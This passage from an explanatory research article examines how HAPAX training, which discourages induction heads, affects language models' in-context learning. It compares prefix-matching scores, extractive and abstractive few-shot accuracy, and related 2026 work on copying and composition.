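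In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reach a prefix-matching score above 80%. Their scores rise suddenly early in training and then decline. Only one HAPAX head gets above 80%, and its scores rise gradually over about 1,800 steps. Şahin and colleagues repeated the comparison using two other random seeds, different hardware and a different number format. Eight and nine heads passed 80% in the ordinary models, compared with one and two in the HAPAX models.

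As long as copying lowers the loss, training tends to produce it in some form, so a low prefix-matching score doesn't prove that a model has stopped copying. Before settling on HAPAX, the researchers tried adding the score to the loss as a penalty. When they calculated the penalty on artificial random sequences, the model stopped matching prefixes in those sequences but still matched them in natural text. When they calculated it on the training text, the score fell, but the model still copied by attending one position away from the one the test checks. They also tried resetting every head whose score passed 0.3. In a model with 160 million parameters, this produced three times as many heads with scores above 0.25 as ordinary training did.

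The paper doesn't give the penalised model's in-context learning score. That score could have helped test the 2022 hypothesis, because the model copied without heads that meet the usual criterion for induction heads. If the score jumped as usual, the jump would depend on copying in general and not on heads with one particular attention pattern.

Most of the heads in HAPAX that still match prefixes make the model less likely to repeat the earlier continuation. Of the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lower the probability of the correct token on repeated random sequences, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. Training may have preserved the matching because a model has to find an earlier continuation in order to avoid it, and an induction head's attention pattern locates that continuation.

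As another explanation, the researchers suggest that some heads happen to lean towards prefix matching before any training. They took the output of the ordinary model's layer 4 at step 5,000, which contains information from previous-token heads, and inserted it into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Two of the three strongest prefix-matching heads in the finished HAPAX model were among the heads that responded to this input. The initial lean may explain which heads end up matching prefixes, but it is much too small to explain a score above 0.8.

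### The usual score no longer jumps

In the two extra runs, the ordinary model's in-context learning score peaks at 0.45 nats at step 1,600, after about 3.4 billion tokens, and then stays at about 0.42. This closely replicates the 2022 result, with nearly the same level and a peak within the main window that Olsson and colleagues gave. HAPAX's score stays near zero until step 1,800 and then falls below zero, which means the model predicts token 500 worse than token 50.

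Discouraging induction removes both the sudden growth of induction heads and the sudden gain in in-context learning, as Olsson and colleagues measure it. This result agrees with their hypothesis, and of the two causal graphs, only the chain predicts it.

But part of the agreement follows from the design. The score counts all tokens, including the ones that HAPAX gives no credit for. By token 500, more tokens have followed earlier occurrences of the current token than by token 50, and HAPAX has learned to rule them all out, often wrongly. That alone could push the score below zero. The training also discourages every other way of predicting repeated pairs. The missing jump is therefore evidence that the score depends on repeated pairs, but it can't show that induction heads are the only mechanism that predicts them.

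The score on tokens that copying can't predict is more informative. The ordinary model's score on these tokens doesn't jump, but errors by its induction heads could be hiding a sudden gain from other circuits. HAPAX has few working induction heads to make such errors, so if other circuits were producing a large, sudden gain at the same moment, its score should have jumped. Instead, its score also rises gradually, and Şahin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two models.

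HAPAX can lower its loss on uncopyable tokens by learning to rule out the token that copying would predict, which makes the comparison with the ordinary model harder to interpret. Suppose "Mr Dursley" appears early in a text and "Mr" is later followed by a new name. An ordinary model might give "Dursley" a probability of 0.3 and the new name 0.07. A model that rules out "Dursley" can spread the 0.3 proportionally over the other candidates, which raises the new name to 0.07 / 0.7, or 0.1. Its loss falls from 2.66 to 2.30 nats although it has learned nothing more about the text. This may be why HAPAX has a lower loss than the ordinary model on uncopyable tokens at both positions, so the lower loss isn't good evidence of better language modelling.

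### Copied answers and produced answers

Few-shot tasks can test two kinds of in-context learning separately. In some tasks the answer is in the prompt and the model has to copy it, for example by naming the first of three listed words. In others the model has to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". The researchers call these extractive and abstractive tasks, following *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*.

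HAPAX does much worse than the ordinary model when it has to copy. The difference is statistically significant on 24 of the 28 extractive tasks, and the ordinary model is better on 23 of those. Accuracy at naming the first of three words falls from 94.9% to 19.1%. Strict induction doesn't solve this task. In "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", it would repeat "foil" after the second colon, but the right answer is "pen". HAPAX training would give credit for "pen", since "pen" hasn't followed a colon before. HAPAX therefore also gets worse at copying tokens that its training doesn't leave out. Either learning induction normally helps a model learn other kinds of copying, or HAPAX's tendency to avoid repetition extends to them.

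The 34 abstractive tasks give a very different result. Every prompt contained five solved examples. In the standard version, an example may happen to have the same answer as the question, which lets a model succeed by repeating it. The researchers therefore ran a second version that excludes such examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Kind of task | Ordinary, standard | HAPAX, standard | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
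|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or counting letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

HAPAX was nearly as accurate on average as the ordinary model in the standard version of the tasks, and more accurate in the second version, where the answer never appears in the examples. The ordinary model lost more than a quarter of its accuracy in the second version, so some of its correct answers in the standard version came from copying. Both models did better with five examples than with one on most tasks, which suggests that they were using the examples and not only recalling facts.

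In the runs with other seeds, accuracy with the answer excluded stays below 3% for both the ordinary model and HAPAX until step 3,000, or about 6.3 billion tokens, and then rises in both at the same time. The ordinary model's in-context learning score peaks earlier, at step 1,600. The ability to produce answers therefore starts to develop well after the phase change, and it starts no later in HAPAX, which never goes through one. If strong induction heads had to form first, HAPAX should have developed this ability later or not at all.

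The results are similar for the larger models. At 2.8 billion parameters, the ordinary model scores 23.0% and HAPAX scores 25.2% in the standard version. With the answer excluded, the ordinary model scores 18.4% and HAPAX scores 30.3%. The ordinary model is still better on all 28 extractive tasks.

### An advantage from avoiding repetition

HAPAX's lead with the answer excluded overstates its ability to do the tasks. The clearest case is the sentiment task, which asks whether a review is positive or negative. If the right answer is "positive" and the researchers exclude it from the examples, all five examples end in "negative". A model that tends to repeat will answer "negative", while one that avoids repetition can answer correctly by giving the other label, without using the review's content.

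| Sentiment task, accuracy in percent | Ordinary | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, standard | 64.6 | 17.4 |
| 1 billion parameters, answer excluded | 2.7 | 36.8 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, standard | 61.9 | 28.8 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, answer excluded | 20.6 | 86.7 |

When both labels appear in the examples, HAPAX does much worse than guessing, as a model that avoids both would. Its score of 86.7% at the larger size probably comes mostly from eliminating the label that appears in the examples.

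Elimination of this kind explains only a small part of HAPAX's overall lead. Without the three classification tasks, the ordinary billion-parameter model would score about 16% with the answer excluded, and HAPAX about 22.5%. Most of the other tasks have too many possible answers for elimination to work. Avoiding repetition can keep a model from giving "walked" as the past tense of "sing", but the model still has to produce "sang". HAPAX scores 78.2% on past tenses and the ordinary model 55.3%. Some of that lead probably comes from avoiding the common mistake of repeating a word, but HAPAX has clearly learned to produce answers.

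The figures are stronger evidence that HAPAX retains this ability than that it improves it. The significance tests compare two models on many questions, so they account for luck in the choice of questions but not for luck in training. The task averages come from one run per method at each size, and the two extra seeds serve mainly to check the shapes of the curves.

Low accuracy is another weakness. Both billion-parameter models get only about 2% of the synonyms and of the translations from Polish right, and scores this low could hide a difference in ability. Harder kinds of reasoning from examples might also depend on induction heads even if these tasks don't. Training ended at 41.7 billion tokens, early in the period when function-vector heads strengthen in ordinary Pythia models. Such heads do form in HAPAX, however, and they matter for its few-shot accuracy.

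### What a defender of the 2022 hypothesis can answer

A defender can accept every HAPAX result and point out that the original measure, the fall in loss, behaved as predicted. This is a fair defence of the narrow claim, but it makes the strong form much less interesting. The strong form would then mean only that a mechanism for continuing repeated text explains a score that mostly measures how well a model continues repeated text.

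A more ambitious defence relies on fuzzy induction, in which a head finds something similar to the current word and uses what followed it. HAPAX leaves out only exact repeats, so it still rewards such heads, and they might produce "Cairo" or translate a word. Concept heads, which copy a word's meaning instead of the exact token, have similar scores in HAPAX and the ordinary model. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* found that concept heads matter more for translation than ordinary induction heads do.

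The results of the stricter version give this defence some support. It removes credit for many approximate repeats within one language, and average accuracy on the 34 tasks falls to 10.9%. Words with the same meaning in two languages usually differ by more than the threshold, so training still rewards matching across languages, and average accuracy on translation rises to 7.9%, almost twice the ordinary model's. Both changes would be expected if in-context learning depends heavily on fuzzy matching. But the stricter rule also drops 52.5% of tokens from the training signal, including many that have nothing to do with copying, and there is no control that drops the same share at random. The stricter model also still produces some answers about as well as the ordinary model. It names 29.1% of capitals correctly, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary model.

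Fuzzy induction can support the hypothesis only if the hypothesis is revised. The 2022 paper argued that the heads that repeat random tokens also perform the fuzzy version. In HAPAX, few heads pass the random-token test, and most of the heads that match best suppress the token they find, yet translation is as good as before. If fuzzy matching explains the translation result, it can develop in heads that aren't induction heads by the original definition. It also isn't clear that all learning from context is a kind of copying. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) studied transformers that had to treat tokens as variables with no fixed meaning. The transformers learned exact copying and a fuzzy version that allows for a change of order, but also strategies that the paper classifies as different in kind from copying.

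A third reply is that a model may have more than one way to develop the same ability. Ordinary models could build their few-shot abilities on induction heads, while HAPAX, which can't do so as easily, develops them another way. The researchers found a sign of this difference when they disabled the two strongest previous-token heads, which brought accuracy almost to zero in the ordinary model but did less damage in HAPAX. HAPAX shows that strong induction heads are unnecessary for producing answers, but not that ordinary models make no use of them. This reply still leaves unexplained why the second way would begin working at about the same training step as the first.

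The copying that remains could also support all three replies. HAPAX still repeats random tokens about a third as often as the ordinary model, so induction is weaker but not gone. A weak induction head might be enough to help other circuits form. The stricter version copies much less, but its lower accuracy makes it a poor test of this possibility.

### Work that separates copying from the heads

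Defenders of the 2022 hypothesis do not seem to have published a direct reply to HAPAX. Two later papers approach the same question differently.

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, made copying easier instead of discouraging it. They added a component at the model's output that compares the current position with all earlier ones and copies tokens from the best matches:

probability of a token = (1 − λ) × ordinary prediction + λ × copied prediction

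The model learns how large λ should be at each position. In models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the added component lowered the loss at every size, and the rest of the model relied on fewer induction heads. On documents of up to 16,000 tokens, the new models' predictions kept improving as the text went on, while those of ordinary models stopped improving after about 1,000 tokens.

In HAPAX, copying and induction heads decline together, so either could explain the fall in the in-context learning score. The model with the new copying component uses context better with fewer induction heads, which suggests that using context depends on the ability to copy, not on the particular heads that usually provide it. Someone who thinks induction heads cause in-context learning could reasonably answer that the new component is effectively an induction head, since it finds an earlier match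 and copies a token. The new models are also better than ordinary models at predicting tokens they don't copy. But Godey and Artzi attribute much of the overall improvement to a stronger training signal reaching the rest of the model, so the better predictions aren't good evidence that copying teaches a model to produce answers.

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which copying an answer and assembling one give different results. A prompt defines endings for made-up words: "or" for big, "um" for one and "nak" for many. It includes the example "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model must then give the form for "big many wug". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak". Repeating what followed "or" in the example gives "wug-or-um", and an induction head would predict the same if each ending were a single token. Of 17 models, six strongly preferred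 the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one and three fell in between.

OLMo-2 7B could reproduce combinations shown in the prompt hundreds of billions of tokens before it could assemble the missing one. Its accuracy at choosing the correct form from four options didn't rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion training tokens, and it couldn't write the missing form without options until about 3.6 trillion. On this task, the ability to produce answers appears after hundreds of times more training tokens than the phase change reported in 2022. That gap is too large for the timing of the induction heads to be useful evidence about what causes the ability.

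Yang and colleagues also tried to suppress copying directly. They trained a 360-million-parameter model further while penalising the ten heads that most favoured the copied answer for attending to the ending in the example. Those heads almost completely stopped attending to it, but the model still never wrote the correct form. A larger model did learn to write it from training on documents that define endings and then ask about them. HAPAX models still received credit for every new pair of tokens, which was enough for them to learn the abstractive tasks about as well as an ordinary model does. HAPAX therefore isn't evidence that blocking copying creates other abilities either.
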